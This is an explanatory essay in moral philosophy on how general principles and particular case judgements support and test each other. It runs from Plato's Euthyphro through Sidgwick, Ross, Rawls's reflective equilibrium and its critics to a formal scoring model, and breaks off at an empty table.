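# Moral principles and particular judgements: fact-free principles and how a theory of value is tested against cases

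## The question and its first answers: Plato, Sidgwick and Ross

People judge particular acts and arrangements to be right or wrong, and they also hold general principles about what is right. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about which of these justifies the other, and whether either can be used to check the other.

Anna borrows a book from a friend and promises to return it on Friday. On Friday it is raining and she would rather stay at home. Most people would say that she ought to take the book back anyway. Their verdict is a *particular judgement*, a judgement about one case, actual or imagined. "People ought to keep their promises" is a *moral principle*, a general statement of what people ought to do, or of what makes acts or arrangements right, wrong, just or good. The principle covers Anna's case. But ought she to return the book because people ought to keep their promises,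 or does the principle deserve belief only because the verdicts on Anna and others in her position seem so clearly right?

If verdicts about cases get all their authority from principles, a person with no independent grasp of the right principles cannot use cases to test a theory of value. If principles instead get their authority from verdicts, someone has to explain whose verdicts count and why. G. A. Cohen changed the dispute in 2003 by arguing that ultimate principles rest on no facts. Developers of AI systems now face a practical version of the dispute when they try to justify the values they write down for those systems.

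### Evidence and explanation, standards and guides

Some of the puzzle disappears once "support" is split into two relations. When a ball rolls off a table and falls, the fall is *evidence* for the law of gravity, and the law is the *explanation* of the fall. Each supports the other without circularity, because the fall gives a reason to believe the law but doesn't make the law true. The same could hold in Anna's case. The verdict that she ought to return the book might be evidence for the principle about promises, while the principle explains why the verdict is true. A person who learned the principle from a hundred cases like hers would not have shown that those cases make it true.

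The analogy has a weakness, though. Anyone can see a ball fall without having heard of gravity, but the parties dispute whether anyone can see that Anna ought to return the book without already relying on something like the principle about promises. If nobody can, the verdict is poor evidence for the principle, because it is only the principle applied to one person.

To explain anything, a generalisation must also cover cases that have not happened and identify the features that make acts right or wrong. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, illustrates the first demand with the claim that it is wrong to harm others. If the claim merely summed up past harms, nobody could infer from it that the next one would be wrong too. Philosophers call a principle that meets both demands a *standard*. A *guide* is a principle that conscientious people can consult to act well more reliably than they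 would without it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates the difference between a standard and a guide to decisions with an example from the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" defines success but is nearly useless to an investor, whereas "have a diversified portfolio" is sound advice that doesn't define success. Most utilitarian philosophers treat as a standard their principle that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and leave everyday decisions to familiar rules such as keeping promises. Kant seems to have meant his categorical imperative (act only on maxims that you could will as universal law) to serve as both.

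Anyone who wants to test a principle by cases needs to know whether it is meant as a guide to making decisions or as a standard of what is right. Suppose that Anna tried to calculate the total good at stake every wet Friday and regularly got it wrong. Her record would count against the utilitarian principle as a guide but not as a standard. Even a good guide has to be applied with judgement. Väyrynen borrows a well-known example from the philosophy of law, in which people who know the rule against vehicles in the park must still decide whether it applies to a Jeep that stands there as a war memorial.

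None of this yet depends on what moral statements are about, since the question about verdicts and principles arises for realists, expressivists and constructivists alike. Realists hold that moral statements describe facts which do not depend on what anyone thinks of them. Expressivists hold that they express attitudes or prescriptions. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would yield. Väyrynen points out that J. S. Mill and G. E. Moore thought that principles capture general moral facts and R. M. Hare thought that they express prescriptions, yet all three took some form of utilitarianism as the fundamental principle of morality.

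### Socrates asks for a model

The oldest well-known version of the problem is in Plato's *Euthyphro* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914). Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father for murder. A hired workman on the family's farm in Naxos had killed a slave in a drunken rage. The father tied the workman up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the answer came. Euthyphro's relatives think it unholy for a son to prosecute his father, but Euthyphro is certain they are wrong and claims to know exactly what is holy and unholy.

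Socrates asks Euthyphro what holiness is (other translators write "piety"). Euthyphro answers with a case, saying that holiness is what he is doing now. Socrates objects that he did not ask for one or two of the many holy acts. He wants the single "aspect", or form, by which all holy acts are holy. He means to keep his eye "fixed upon it and employ it as a model", so that he can call an act holy if it agrees with the model and unholy if it does not (6d–e in the standard numbering of Plato's text).

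So the form has to be both a standard, since it makes holy acts holy, and a guide, since Socrates will look to it when a case is in doubt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Socrates demands that a definition of holiness fit every kind of holiness, fit nothing that is not holy, and explain why holy people or acts are holy.

Euthyphro tries again, defining the holy as what is dear to the gods. Socrates replies that the gods quarrel. He says that people settle disagreements about number by arithmetic and about weight by using scales, but that neither gods nor men have a comparable way to settle disagreements about right and wrong. He adds that nobody in a law court argues that a wrongdoer ought to go unpunished. Litigants argue about who the wrongdoer is, what he did and when. Agreement on the principle that wrongdoers ought to be punished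 therefore does nothing to settle whether Euthyphro should prosecute.

Euthyphro then narrows his definition to what *all* the gods love. Socrates asks (10a) whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro thinks that they love it because it is holy, and with that he gives up his definition. If the gods did love all holy acts and no others, their love would be perfect evidence of holiness, but it still would not be what makes the acts holy. Similarly, a theory can give the true verdict on every case and be wrong about why the verdicts are true, which limits what we can establish by checking it against cases, however many we check.

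In 1966 the British philosopher P. T. Geach questioned how such an inquiry could begin. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf, 2004) reports that Geach took Plato's Socrates to believe that nobody can know that a term applies to something without being able to give a general criterion for applying it. Examples then seem useless for finding the criterion, because people cannot know that any example is genuine until they have the criterion. Geach thought the belief he attributed to Socrates was false, because people know "heaps of things" that they cannot define. In his view, two people can look for a criterion of holiness if they roughly agree on which acts are holy, or check whether a given act is holy if they agree on a criterion. The discussion is futile only if they agree on neither, since they then cannot tell whether they mean the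 same thing by the word.

Scholars dispute whether Socrates makes this mistake. Gerasimos Santas observed that Socrates rejects examples as answers to his question but can still use them to work towards an answer. In the *Laches*, for instance, Socrates grants that soldiers who stay in rank and do not run are courageous, mentions other kinds of courageous people, and asks what they all have in common. Gregory Vlastos argued that the Socrates of the earliest dialogues can recognise instances without a definition. In the *Crito*, Socrates concludes, without defining justice, that it would be unjust to escape from prison. Vlastos attributed the passages in the *Hippias Major* and the *Meno* that suggest otherwise to a later phase of Plato's thought.

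Wolfsdorf finds Socrates pursuing definitions in the same way throughout the early dialogues, so he sees no later phase to which the awkward passages could belong. In one of these passages, Socrates describes a questioner who heard him praise parts of some speeches as beautiful and asked how he could know this when he could not say what the beautiful is. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith think the rebuke concerns expertise. On their reading, someone without a definition may know a few instances of beautiful things but cannot judge beautiful things in general. Wolfsdorf replies that Socrates was judging ordinary speeches in ordinary circumstances, and would have had no reason to go home angry with himself if he thought he had knowledge in such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is more cautious and finds no text that unequivocally commits Socrates to the strong view.

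The textual question will probably remain open, but one of Wolfsdorf's replies matters outside Plato scholarship. He points out that in the *Crito* Socrates strongly believes that escape would be unjust but does not claim to *know* it. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues similarly that Geach's fallacy is not a fallacy, because although one cannot know without a definition that an example is genuine, the example may still be useful. If so, one can give definitions priority in knowledge and still test them by cases. To count against a proposed principle, a verdict does not have to be knowledge, only more credible than the principle. But we still need a reason to think that someone who cannot define justice has credible beliefs about it.

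### Where to begin

Roderick Chisholm, an American epistemologist, discussed the general form of this difficulty in 1973 under an old name, the problem of the criterion. People need a criterion to tell genuine knowledge from counterfeit knowledge. But to test a criterion, they must check that it separates the two correctly, which they can do only if they can already tell them apart.

Chisholm distinguished three responses. People can begin with cases in which they take themselves to know something, and work out a criterion from those. They can begin with a criterion, and accept only what meets it. Or they can conclude that neither the cases nor the criterion is available until the other is in place, and become sceptics. Chisholm himself began with cases, and he admitted that he could not defend the choice without begging the question. (He called this "particularism". The label is unlucky,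 because in ethics the same word now stands for the view that sound moral judgement does not depend on there being true general principles.)

Applied to ethics, Geach's approach starts from cases, as does anyone who rejects a theory because it would let Anna keep the book. On this approach, a theory that gets enough clear cases wrong is false. Socrates, as Wolfsdorf describes him, needs the criterion before he can claim to know any verdict, so for him a conflict between a theory and a case doesn't show which is wrong. A sceptic learns nothing from the conflict. Twentieth-century philosophers added the proposal that people should adjust their verdicts and principles to each other until the two are consistent, a method known as reflective equilibrium.

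### Sidgwick's four tests

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick looked for self-evident principles to start from, meaning principles that a person could know without deriving them from anything else. In *Methods of Ethics* (seventh edition, 1907), he recognised that many supposed axioms of ethics are worthless. Some lead back to common opinion with all its imperfections. Others are circular, as when someone defines justice as giving people their due but can explain what is due to them only as what justice requires. He therefore set four conditions that a proposition must meet before anyone should treat it as certain, and he thought that the premises of any serious inquiry must at least come close to meeting them.

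*Clarity.* The terms of the proposition must be clear and precise.

*Reflection.* Its self-evidence must hold up under careful attention. Sidgwick thought people easily mistake strong feelings, or opinions they have heard often enough, for intuitions. His best example is etiquette. Members of polite society seem to see what is polite as immediately and clearly as they see what is right, and it takes some thought to notice that the rules rest only on custom. People readily spot this conventional element in the morality of others, and Sidgwick says they should suspect it in their own.

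*Consistency.* Propositions that a person accepts as self-evident must not conflict. Sidgwick complained that moralists treat such conflicts as a nuisance to sort out later, when a conflict proves that at least one of the propositions needs qualifying. The qualified version may not be at all obvious, even if the simple one seemed so.

*Agreement.* Truth is the same for all minds, so if another person denies what I find evident, one of us is mistaken. If I have no more reason to suspect the other person of error than myself, I have to fall back for now to something like neutrality.

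Sidgwick held that most maxims of common-sense morality fail because they cannot be both clear and generally accepted. Nearly everyone assents to them as vague generalities, but the agreement breaks up when somebody tries to make them precise enough to use. For example, everyone agrees that promises bind. People disagree about whether Anna's promise to return the book binds her if her friend lied to get the promise, or if returning the book would now harm the friend. A rule that lists all the exceptions is no longer self-evident to anyone.

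Common-sense judgements still had a role for Sidgwick. Throughout, he asks his readers first whether they can state a clear and self-evident principle for each part of conduct, and then whether people of common sense actually apply it. He holds that the absence of disagreement is an indispensable condition of certainty, although agreement alone never makes a proposition self-evident. Common opinion is also useful in persuasion. *The establishment of ethical first principles* (1879) considers a philosopher whose first principles, being first, need no proof, but who finds that hardly anyone accepts them without a defence. Sidgwick resolves this difficulty with Aristotle's distinction between what is prior by nature and what is prior in a particular person's mind. A principle may depend on nothing else for its truth, yet a given reader may still need an argument that leads to it from things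 the reader already believes.

On this view, cases can reveal faults in a principle, by showing that it is vague or that a competent judge rejects what follows from it. They can also lead a person to a principle, but its certainty cannot rest on them. Sidgwick is surprisingly relaxed about whose judgements matter. He takes common sense to be the opinion of those "on whose moral judgment" the reader "is prepared to rely", so a reader who relies only on like-minded people will find the test of agreement easy to pass.

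### Ross: certain principles, uncertain verdicts

The consistency test is hard for common sense to pass, partly because Sidgwick treats its maxims as unqualified rules about what a person must do. Suppose Anna is taking a book to someone, as she promised, when she comes across an injured cyclist. "Keep your promises" and "help people in distress" now require incompatible acts, so if both rules are unqualified, at least one is false as stated.

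Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, removes the conflict by changing what the maxims mean. Anna has a *prima facie duty* to return the book and another to help the cyclist. An act is a prima facie duty if being of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, would make it her duty proper if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the phrase, which suggests a first impression that may prove illusory. He meant a real feature of the situation that persists when something else outweighs it. Someone who rightly breaks a promise to relieve distress still feels compunction, and owes it to the other person to make up for the breach somehow. Ross's provisional list has seven duties: fidelity to promises, reparation for wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and not injuring others.

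Ross explains the idea by comparison with gravity. Each force on a body tends to move it in a certain way, but its actual movement depends on all the forces together. Similarly, an act tends to be right in so far as it keeps a promise and wrong in so far as it leaves someone in distress, but whether it is actually right depends on its whole nature. The comparison is limited because gravity is a cause, whereas telling a lie does not *cause* an act to tend to be wrong. He likens the relation to the one between the attributes of a geometrical figure.

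Ross says that these principles are self-evident, "just as a mathematical axiom" is, but that nobody starts out knowing them. In his account, a child finds that two matches and two more make four, then that two balls on a wire and two more make four, and on reflection comes to see that it is of the nature of two and two to make four. Likewise, a person sees that a particular act would be prima facie right because it would fulfil a promise, and then sees the same of another act. Once mature enough to think in general terms, the person grasps that any fulfilment of a promise is, by its nature, prima facie right.

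Philosophers call this process intuitive induction. In ordinary induction, a biologist who has seen a thousand white swans has a sample, and the next swan may be black. Ross's promises instead give the person an occasion to see a connection that holds necessarily, so further cases do not make it more probable. As with the ball, evidence and explanation therefore run in opposite directions. The person learns from the particular case first, but the principle, once grasped, needs no evidence beyond itself.

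Ross thinks we can never be certain what Anna should do, all things considered. For him, a statement is certain only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises. The final verdict is not self-evident, because every act has many features, some that tend to make it right and some that tend to make it wrong, and it will have effects on people that nobody can trace. Nor does the verdict follow from the principles of prima facie duty. They identify what counts for and against an act, but no further principle fixes how these considerations add up. Ross compares the verdict to the judgement of a poem. A reader can see that certain qualities make the poem beautiful and that others detract from it, but cannot deduce from them how beautiful it is on the whole. The analogy with mathematics stops here, since no triangle has one property that tends to make its angles equal and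 another that tends to make them unequal. Ross calls the final verdict a "considered opinion (it is never more)", and quotes Aristotle to the effect that the decision rests with perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classes him as a generalist about prima facie duty and a particularist about overall duty.

Ross nevertheless tests theories against cases. He argues against the theory, which he attributes to Moore, that acts are right because they produce more good than any alternative. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom one has promised nothing, with all other consequences equal. On Moore's theory, one ought to break the promise to gain one extra unit of good. Ross thinks that hardly anyone, on reflection, will find that self-evident.

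Utilitarians reply that the other consequences are never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens general trust by some amount *x*, and breaking it weakens trust by some amount *y*. The comparison is then between 1,000 + *x* and 1,001 − *y*, and keeping the promise does more good as long as *x* + *y* is greater than 1. Ross answers by supposing that the good to B is 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*, with *z* as small as one likes. After the loss of trust, breaking the promise yields 1,000 + *x* + *z* and keeping it yields 1,000 + *x*, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it for the sake of *z*. Ross also imagines two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Whether the promise is kept could not affect anyone's general confidence in promises, and Ross suspects that anyone who thinks the duty has vanished has not reflected on what a promise is.

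This use of cases is in some tension with Ross's view that final verdicts are only ever probable opinion, since such a verdict about A and B cannot refute Moore with certainty. Ross could answer that he has stipulated the consequences, so the unknown effects that make real decisions uncertain do not arise. But the promise must still be weighed against the extra good, and he admits that he can give no general rules for this. The example most securely supports a more modest judgement, that a promise counts for something apart from the good it produces, though how much it counts for remains a matter of opinion. This is a judgement about prima facie duty, which Ross does think people can know, and it is enough to refute the claim that producing good is the *only* thing that makes acts right.

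Ross states his general method more bluntly than Sidgwick ever does. He holds that part of what people describe as "what we think" about morality is knowledge, and that theories must be tested against it, not the reverse. He calls the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science. Some of these convictions are illusory, and he thinks people should reject one when it conflicts with others that stand up better to reflection, but not merely because a theory requires it. Ross grants that it would be a mistake to base physics on what educated people think about physics, since physicists can check opinions against observation. In ethics, he says, there is nothing beyond these convictions to check them against.

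Sidgwick's remarks on etiquette raise an obvious worry here. Well-educated people of one time and place may share a conviction because they share an upbringing, and it will feel the same to them whether or not that is its source. Ross has a partial defence. He separates the essential convictions, such as the one about promises, from fallible opinions about the good or harm that particular institutions do, and says he finds little difficulty in telling them apart in his own case. He also thinks that the convictions of "the best people" draw on the moral reflection of many generations. But he offers no independent way to identify the best people. He admits that he can prove nothing to a reader who does not find it evident that a promise creates a claim, and he can only ask that reader to reflect again.

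## Adjusting judgements and principles to each other: Goodman, Rawls and their critics

Ross thought that in ethics, educated people's convictions can be checked only against each other, and logic may be in the same position. People justify an inference by citing a rule, but it is not obvious what justifies the rule. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that rules and the inferences people accept in practice are justified by their fit with each other. When a rule and an inference clash, people change whichever they are less willing to keep. Goodman admitted that this justification is circular but denied that the circle is vicious.

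Suppose Anna believes that if it has rained, the street is wet. She sees that the street is wet and concludes that it must have rained. Her rule is that one may infer "*p*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*q*". But the same rule would let her infer that Ben is in Paris from "if Ben is in Paris, he is in France" and "Ben is in France". She judges that inference invalid, so she drops the rule. She then has to revise her judgement that her inference about the rain was valid, although nothing had seemed wrong with it before.

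Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, credit Goodman with first proposing this method and John Rawls with bringing it into ethics and naming it *reflective equilibrium*. The method does not require deciding in advance whether cases or criteria come first, which Chisholm thought was necessary.

### Who judges, and under what conditions

Rawls had published a method for ethics a few years before Goodman's book. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable way to decide which of several competing interests should prevail. He thought that the objectivity of ethics depends on the answer, not on whether values exist as entities or whether moral codes vary around the world. In his view, science is objective because inductive logic gives people a reasonable way to test its claims, and ethics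 is objective if people have a comparable way to test moral rules.

Rawls begins his test by specifying whose verdicts count. A *competent judge* needs no more than normal intelligence, because Rawls assumes that moral insight doesn't take brilliance. The judge knows what an average intelligent person knows about the world, as well as the facts of the case. The judge is also reasonable, which for Rawls means following the evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider, and allowing for one's own prejudices. Finally, the judge has a sympathetic knowledge of the interests in conflict. Nobody has first-hand experience of every interest, so a judge must be able to imagine what an interest means to the people who have it. The judge must also appraise each interest as carefully as if it were the judge's own.

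Rawls deliberately defines competent judges without mentioning their verdicts or principles. He wants to count the fact that competent judges seem to apply a principle intuitively as one reason for accepting it. If he had defined them as people who apply that principle, their agreement with it would be no evidence. He also refuses to define competence by race, class or institution, because such traits have no known connection with coming to know anything, and he calls defining it that way a mark of ideology. Ross had appealed to "the best people" without saying how to recognise them. Rawls gives criteria, though he concedes that they are vague and that some people will be borderline.

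Competent judges can still judge badly, so Rawls also restricts which of their judgements count. A *considered judgement* has to meet seven conditions. The judge must not face punishment, or any other foreseeable consequence, for deciding one way rather than another, and must not stand to gain from the decision. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary and fairly easy one. This excludes all hypothetical cases, including Ross's two men dying alone. The judge must have inquired into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair chance to speak. The judge must feel certain of the verdict. The verdict must also be stable, meaning that competent judges generally decide similar cases the same way at other times and places. If a third decide one way, a third the opposite way and a third don't know, none of their verdicts counts.

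The seventh condition is that the judgement be "intuitive with respect to ethical principles". Rawls means that the judge must not have reached it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles, as far as introspection can tell. The judgement need not be quick or instinctive, and it can follow a long inquiry into the facts and much thought about the effects of different decisions.

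This condition makes the cases an independent test. Suppose a utilitarian decides a hundred disputes by calculating total welfare, and someone then offers the verdicts as evidence for utilitarianism. The verdicts would fit the theory perfectly even if it were false. Rawls says that people "cannot test a principle honestly" with judgements they used the principle to reach. If other judges reach the same verdicts without calculating welfare, the fit is informative, because their verdicts could have conflicted with the theory.

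This protection is incomplete in two ways. Introspection shows only which principles a judge knowingly applied, and someone brought up on a principle may apply it without noticing. Rawls also lets an intuitive judgement follow from a common-sense rule, and his example is that promises ought to be kept. That is reasonable if the aim is to test the more abstract principles for ranking people's claims that he goes on to propose. But if Anna reached her verdict about the book by applying the rule about promises, then by Rawls's own argument her verdict cannot test that rule.

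Once the judgements have been collected, the next task is to find an *explication* of them, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who consciously applied them to the same verdict in each case. Rawls insists that an explication is not a theory of what moral words mean or of what caused the verdicts. It is satisfactory if it fits the verdicts, whether they come from a perception of moral truth or from a strict childhood. The only way to fault it is to find a considered judgement that it contradicts or fails to cover.

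Rawls sets four tests for a principle, the first of which is whether it fits the verdicts. The second is whether it can win the acceptance of competent judges when they discuss it freely and compare it with their own considered judgements. The third is whether it resolves cases that have so far puzzled people, such as the problem of punishment, in a way that nearly all of them find acceptable.

The fourth test applies when the principle conflicts with some considered judgements. The principle passes if people who face the conflict come to think that the judgements were mistaken. Rawls would like some explanation of the mistake, such as a factual error or a narrow bias, but he does not require one. He observes that competent people often blame others for character traits that those others would have had even if they had chosen otherwise. When told that this breaks the rule against condemning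 people for such traits, they frequently withdraw the blame and keep the rule. So in 1951 Rawls already lets principles correct judgements about cases, although the judgements come first and have to meet stricter conditions.

### Every level of generality

Rawls relaxed several of these conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, considered judgements there are those in which people's moral capacities are most likely to show themselves without distortion. The person must have the ability, opportunity and desire to reach the right decision. Someone who is ill-informed, frightened or about to profit from the answer fails one of these three requirements. Rawls still discards hesitant judgements.

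But Rawls no longer requires the judgements to be about particular cases. His standard examples of firm convictions in 1971, that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, are already general, and in a 1974 lecture he said outright that people have considered judgements at all levels of generality, from particular situations up to first principles. *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, points out that he also dropped the ban on consciously applying principles. None of his later conditions excludes a judgement because of where it came from.

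These changes make the method more realistic, since many people are surer that racial discrimination is unjust than they are of any verdict about a particular employer. But they weaken the independent test, because the same sentence can now be both a considered judgement and a principle under examination. The Stanford entry separates the two roles by saying that judgements express what a person thinks, whereas principles are candidate descriptions of it. The distinction is clear, but it does not prevent a utilitarian from counting the principle of utility as a firm conviction and then finding that utilitarianism fits their convictions.

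Some philosophers want to restore the older test. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* proposes that public opinion should supply the considered judgements about cases, because the public's judgements are less tainted by commitments to principles than philosophers' are. This responds to Rawls's worry of 1951, but it replaces one bias with another if the public's verdicts come from unexamined custom.

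Rawls offered a much wider search in place of the older safeguard. In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit the judgements he or she started with and makes only minor corrections. Rawls described this state but did not recommend it. In a *wide* one, the person considers every principle that might plausibly fit those judgements, and all the relevant philosophical arguments, and may end up with a radically different sense of justice. Here hypothetical cases again serve as arguments for and against principles. Rawls doubted that anyone could complete the search. In practice he compared his own theory with a few familiar rivals, and regarded this as a step closer to the ideal.

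### Daniels and the smuggled judgement

Norman Daniels developed the wide version furthest. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), he blamed much of the trouble over justification in ethics on the common assumption that a moral theory has only two tiers, a set of judgements and a set of principles that account for them. On that assumption, it is hard to see how to justify the theory without giving the judgements a privileged status and calling them intuitions.

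Daniels therefore added a third tier of background theories, which may be moral or non-moral, including theories of the person, of morality's role in society, and of how psychology and economics work. (Rawls took care to fit his principles of justice to psychological and economic facts, and G. A. Cohen later objected to letting facts in at that level.) A background theory can support a principle independently of how well the principle fits the cases. Similarly, scientists treat one generalisation as a law because it coheres with well-supported theory, and dismiss as accidental another that fits the observations equally well.

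This works only if the background theory has support of its own. Daniels therefore imposed an *independence constraint*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that none of a person's judgements may support both the principles and the background theories.

The entry illustrates what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose Ben is convinced that no one should be very badly off, and adopts a principle of justice to match. He then says that two background theories, luck egalitarianism and hard determinism, also lead to his principle. Luck egalitarianism holds that no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choices, and hard determinism holds that no one is responsible for their choices. Together they imply that no one should be badly off at all, so Ben's principle appears to have gained support from both, including a theory about free will.

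But when a friend asks Ben why he believes in hard determinism, he says that otherwise some people would deserve to be very badly off, and no one should be. He is using his original conviction to support the theory that was meant to support it. Without that conviction, Ben has no reason to accept hard determinism, and luck egalitarianism alone permits some people to be very badly off through their own choices. If he had become a determinist by studying physics and the philosophy of action, the argument would have given his principle some new support.

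D. W. Haslett complained that the constraint encourages people to hold back some of the judgements that support their principles and use them later to support background theories. But a judgement that supports the principles still counts as one that does, whether or not anyone holds it back. Michael DePaul thought the constraint superfluous, because anyone who invents background beliefs to suit their moral judgements isn't following the method anyway, and because considering enough cases could weed out accidental generalisations. But people can reason in a circle without meaning to, and considering many cases doesn't help if the same mistake affects them all. Margaret Holmgren seems right to suggest that people should both consider many cases and consult independent theories.

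Even so, the constraint secures only limited independence. It stops Ben from using one judgement twice, but he can still use two different judgements that he absorbed from the same parents, church or newspaper. If he does, the agreement between his principles and his background theory may show only that his upbringing was consistent.

### Prejudice in, prejudice out?

R. M. Hare and Peter Singer made that kind of complaint soon after *A Theory of Justice* appeared. Hare objected that Rawls kept appealing to what "we" would say, which made agreement between Rawls and his readers the test of a moral theory. Singer, who preferred Sidgwick's search for self-evident axioms, suggested that many ordinary moral judgements come from discarded religions, warped attitudes to sex, or customs that once helped a group to survive. If so, a theory that fits them will only systematize inherited prejudice,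 and it might be better to ignore those judgements and start again.

O'Neil (1976), in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, defended Rawls against both. He argued that Rawls relies on judgements that competent judges share, not on intuitions as such. He held that ethics, like science, needs only a rational procedure for justifying principles in order to be objective, and that any such procedure has to appeal to a consensus at some point. He allowed that different societies might have conflicting but equally valid sets of judgements, though he thought it unlikely.

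Consensus corrects for personal quirks but not for prejudices that nearly everyone shares, which were Singer's target. Rawls's requirement of sympathetic knowledge is a better defence. A slave-owner who has to imagine the interests of the people he owns, and to weigh them as carefully as his own, will find it difficult to keep thinking slavery just, however many of his neighbours think so. But the requirement rests on a moral assumption, that everyone's interests deserve the same careful appraisal, and a convinced defender of slavery could reject it for that reason.

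Another reply to Hare concerns his alternative. He hoped to draw moral reasoning from the meaning of moral words, which he kept separate from questions about how people apply the words to cases. *Non-Foundationalism, Holism and Considered Moral Judgements* traces his criticism to that distinction and argues that it depends on rejecting holism (here, the view that people test their beliefs together, not one at a time). On this argument, philosophers who accept holism about science should also accept reflective equilibrium in ethics. The argument does not work against anyone who, like Hare, rejects holism.

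Defenders of wide equilibrium can answer the charge of prejudice, since the method exposes every judgement to criticism from rival principles and background theories. Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, describes as plausible the suggestion that philosophers moved from the narrow to the wide version partly to head off the complaint that the method is conservative. Singer could still point out that a rival principle or theory dislodges a judgement only if the person finds it convincing, and that people with the same prejudices will tend to find the same things convincing.

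Richard Brandt raised a more general doubt in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). The sentences of a novel can all cohere without giving anyone a reason to believe them. Coherence makes a set of beliefs more credible only if some of them are already credible for a reason other than their coherence or the mere fact that someone holds them. There is such a reason for perceptual beliefs, since objects affect people's senses in ways that scientists can describe. Brandt saw nothing comparable for considered moral judgements.

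*Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* concedes part of this. It argues that no other method leads people to rational moral beliefs, but it does not claim the guarantee of a true theory that Brandt wanted. A defender can add that people reasonably relied on their eyes long before anyone had a theory of optics. On that view, an explanation of why some moral judgements are reliable may come late in inquiry, and its absence now is not a reason to distrust them all. But people did eventually develop a theory of optics, and until then they could confirm what they saw by touch. Philosophers have had a long time to find an equivalent for moral judgements, and they still disagree about whether one is possible.

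Others try to meet Brandt's demand directly. The philosopher Catherine Elgin holds that "initially tenable" commitments carry a presumption in their favour, so a person needs a reason to revise them. On her account, they connect the system to something outside it, which matters because a system may be coherent only because it conveniently ignores contrary evidence. This makes reflective equilibrium a modest kind of foundationalism, in which starting judgements have some authority but can still be revised, and their quality matters a great deal.

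In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath attacked the method of reflective equilibrium over the judgements it starts from. They imagined a person whose considered judgements include the claim that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. The person is calm, informed, sincere and confident, and makes every adjustment between judgements and principles correctly. At the end the person still holds the judgement about killing, now with principles to support it. Kelly and McGrath conclude that reaching reflective equilibrium is not enough to make a moral view reasonable, and that the judgements people begin with must already be reasonable.

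According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the method mostly refuse to add this requirement. They say it would settle in advance which beliefs count as justified, when working that out is part of the purpose of the inquiry. The entry's discussion of confidence suggests why one should be careful about filtering out judgements. A person with far-right commitments may also feel some hesitant attraction to equality and liberty, and a rule that discards hesitant judgements would remove the ones that might have changed that person's mind.

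The refusal is reasonable as advice to an inquirer, who can't consult a list of justified beliefs before starting, but it doesn't answer Kelly and McGrath. They deny that equilibrium is enough to make a view reasonable, and the reply gives no reason to think that the random killer's view is reasonable. An outsider with different starting points can say that the killer went wrong at the beginning, but in doing so relies on a judgement that the killer doesn't share.

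### The method in numbers

Many of these disputes are hard to settle because "fit" and "coherence" are vague. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, therefore built a formal model that a computer can run. In the model, a topic is a fixed pool of sentences, some of which logically imply others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences they accept, whether general or particular. A *theory* is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool, which serve as its principles.

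The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three measures. *Account* is the match between the commitments and what the theory implies. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment, when it fails to imply one, and when it implies something the person does not accept. *Systematicity* rises as a theory implies more with fewer principles. *Faithfulness* falls as the person denies or drops commitments held at the start, but adding new ones costs nothing. The total score is a weighted sum:

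*Z* = α<sub>A</sub> × account + α<sub>S</sub> × systematicity + α<sub>F</sub> × faithfulness

The three weights are zero or more and add up to 1.

The person starts with some commitments and chooses the theory that gives the highest total with them. Then the person keeps that theory and chooses the commitments that give the highest total with it. These steps alternate until neither changes anything. The process must stop because no step lowers the total and there are only finitely many combinations. Beisbart and colleagues call a stopping point a reflective equilibrium only if it has the highest total of all possible combinations and its theory and commitments are consistent with each other. In a *full* equilibrium, the theory also implies all the commitments and nothing else.

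A small example with simplified scoring shows how much the result depends on the weights. Anna starts with four verdicts. She ought to return the book, Ben ought to repay a loan as he promised, and Carla ought to help a neighbour move house as she promised. But Dev need not hand over the bicycle he promised to a friend, because the friend lied to get the promise. Anna considers two theories. *Simple* has one principle, that people ought to keep all their promises. *Exception* has two, that people ought to keep any promise they were not deceived into making, and that they need not keep a promise they were deceived into making.

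Let account be the share of the four cases on which theory and commitments agree, and faithfulness the share of Anna's original verdicts that she still holds. Let systematicity be 1 for a theory with one principle and 0.75 for a theory with two. With her original verdicts, Simple scores 0.75 on account, because it conflicts with her verdict on Dev, and 1 on systematicity. Exception scores 1 on account and 0.75 on systematicity. Faithfulness is 1 for both. If Anna keeps Simple and decides that Dev must hand over the bicycle, account rises to 1 and faithfulness drops to 0.75.

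| Weights (account, systematicity, faithfulness) | Simple, original verdicts | Exception, original verdicts | Simple, verdict on Dev reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
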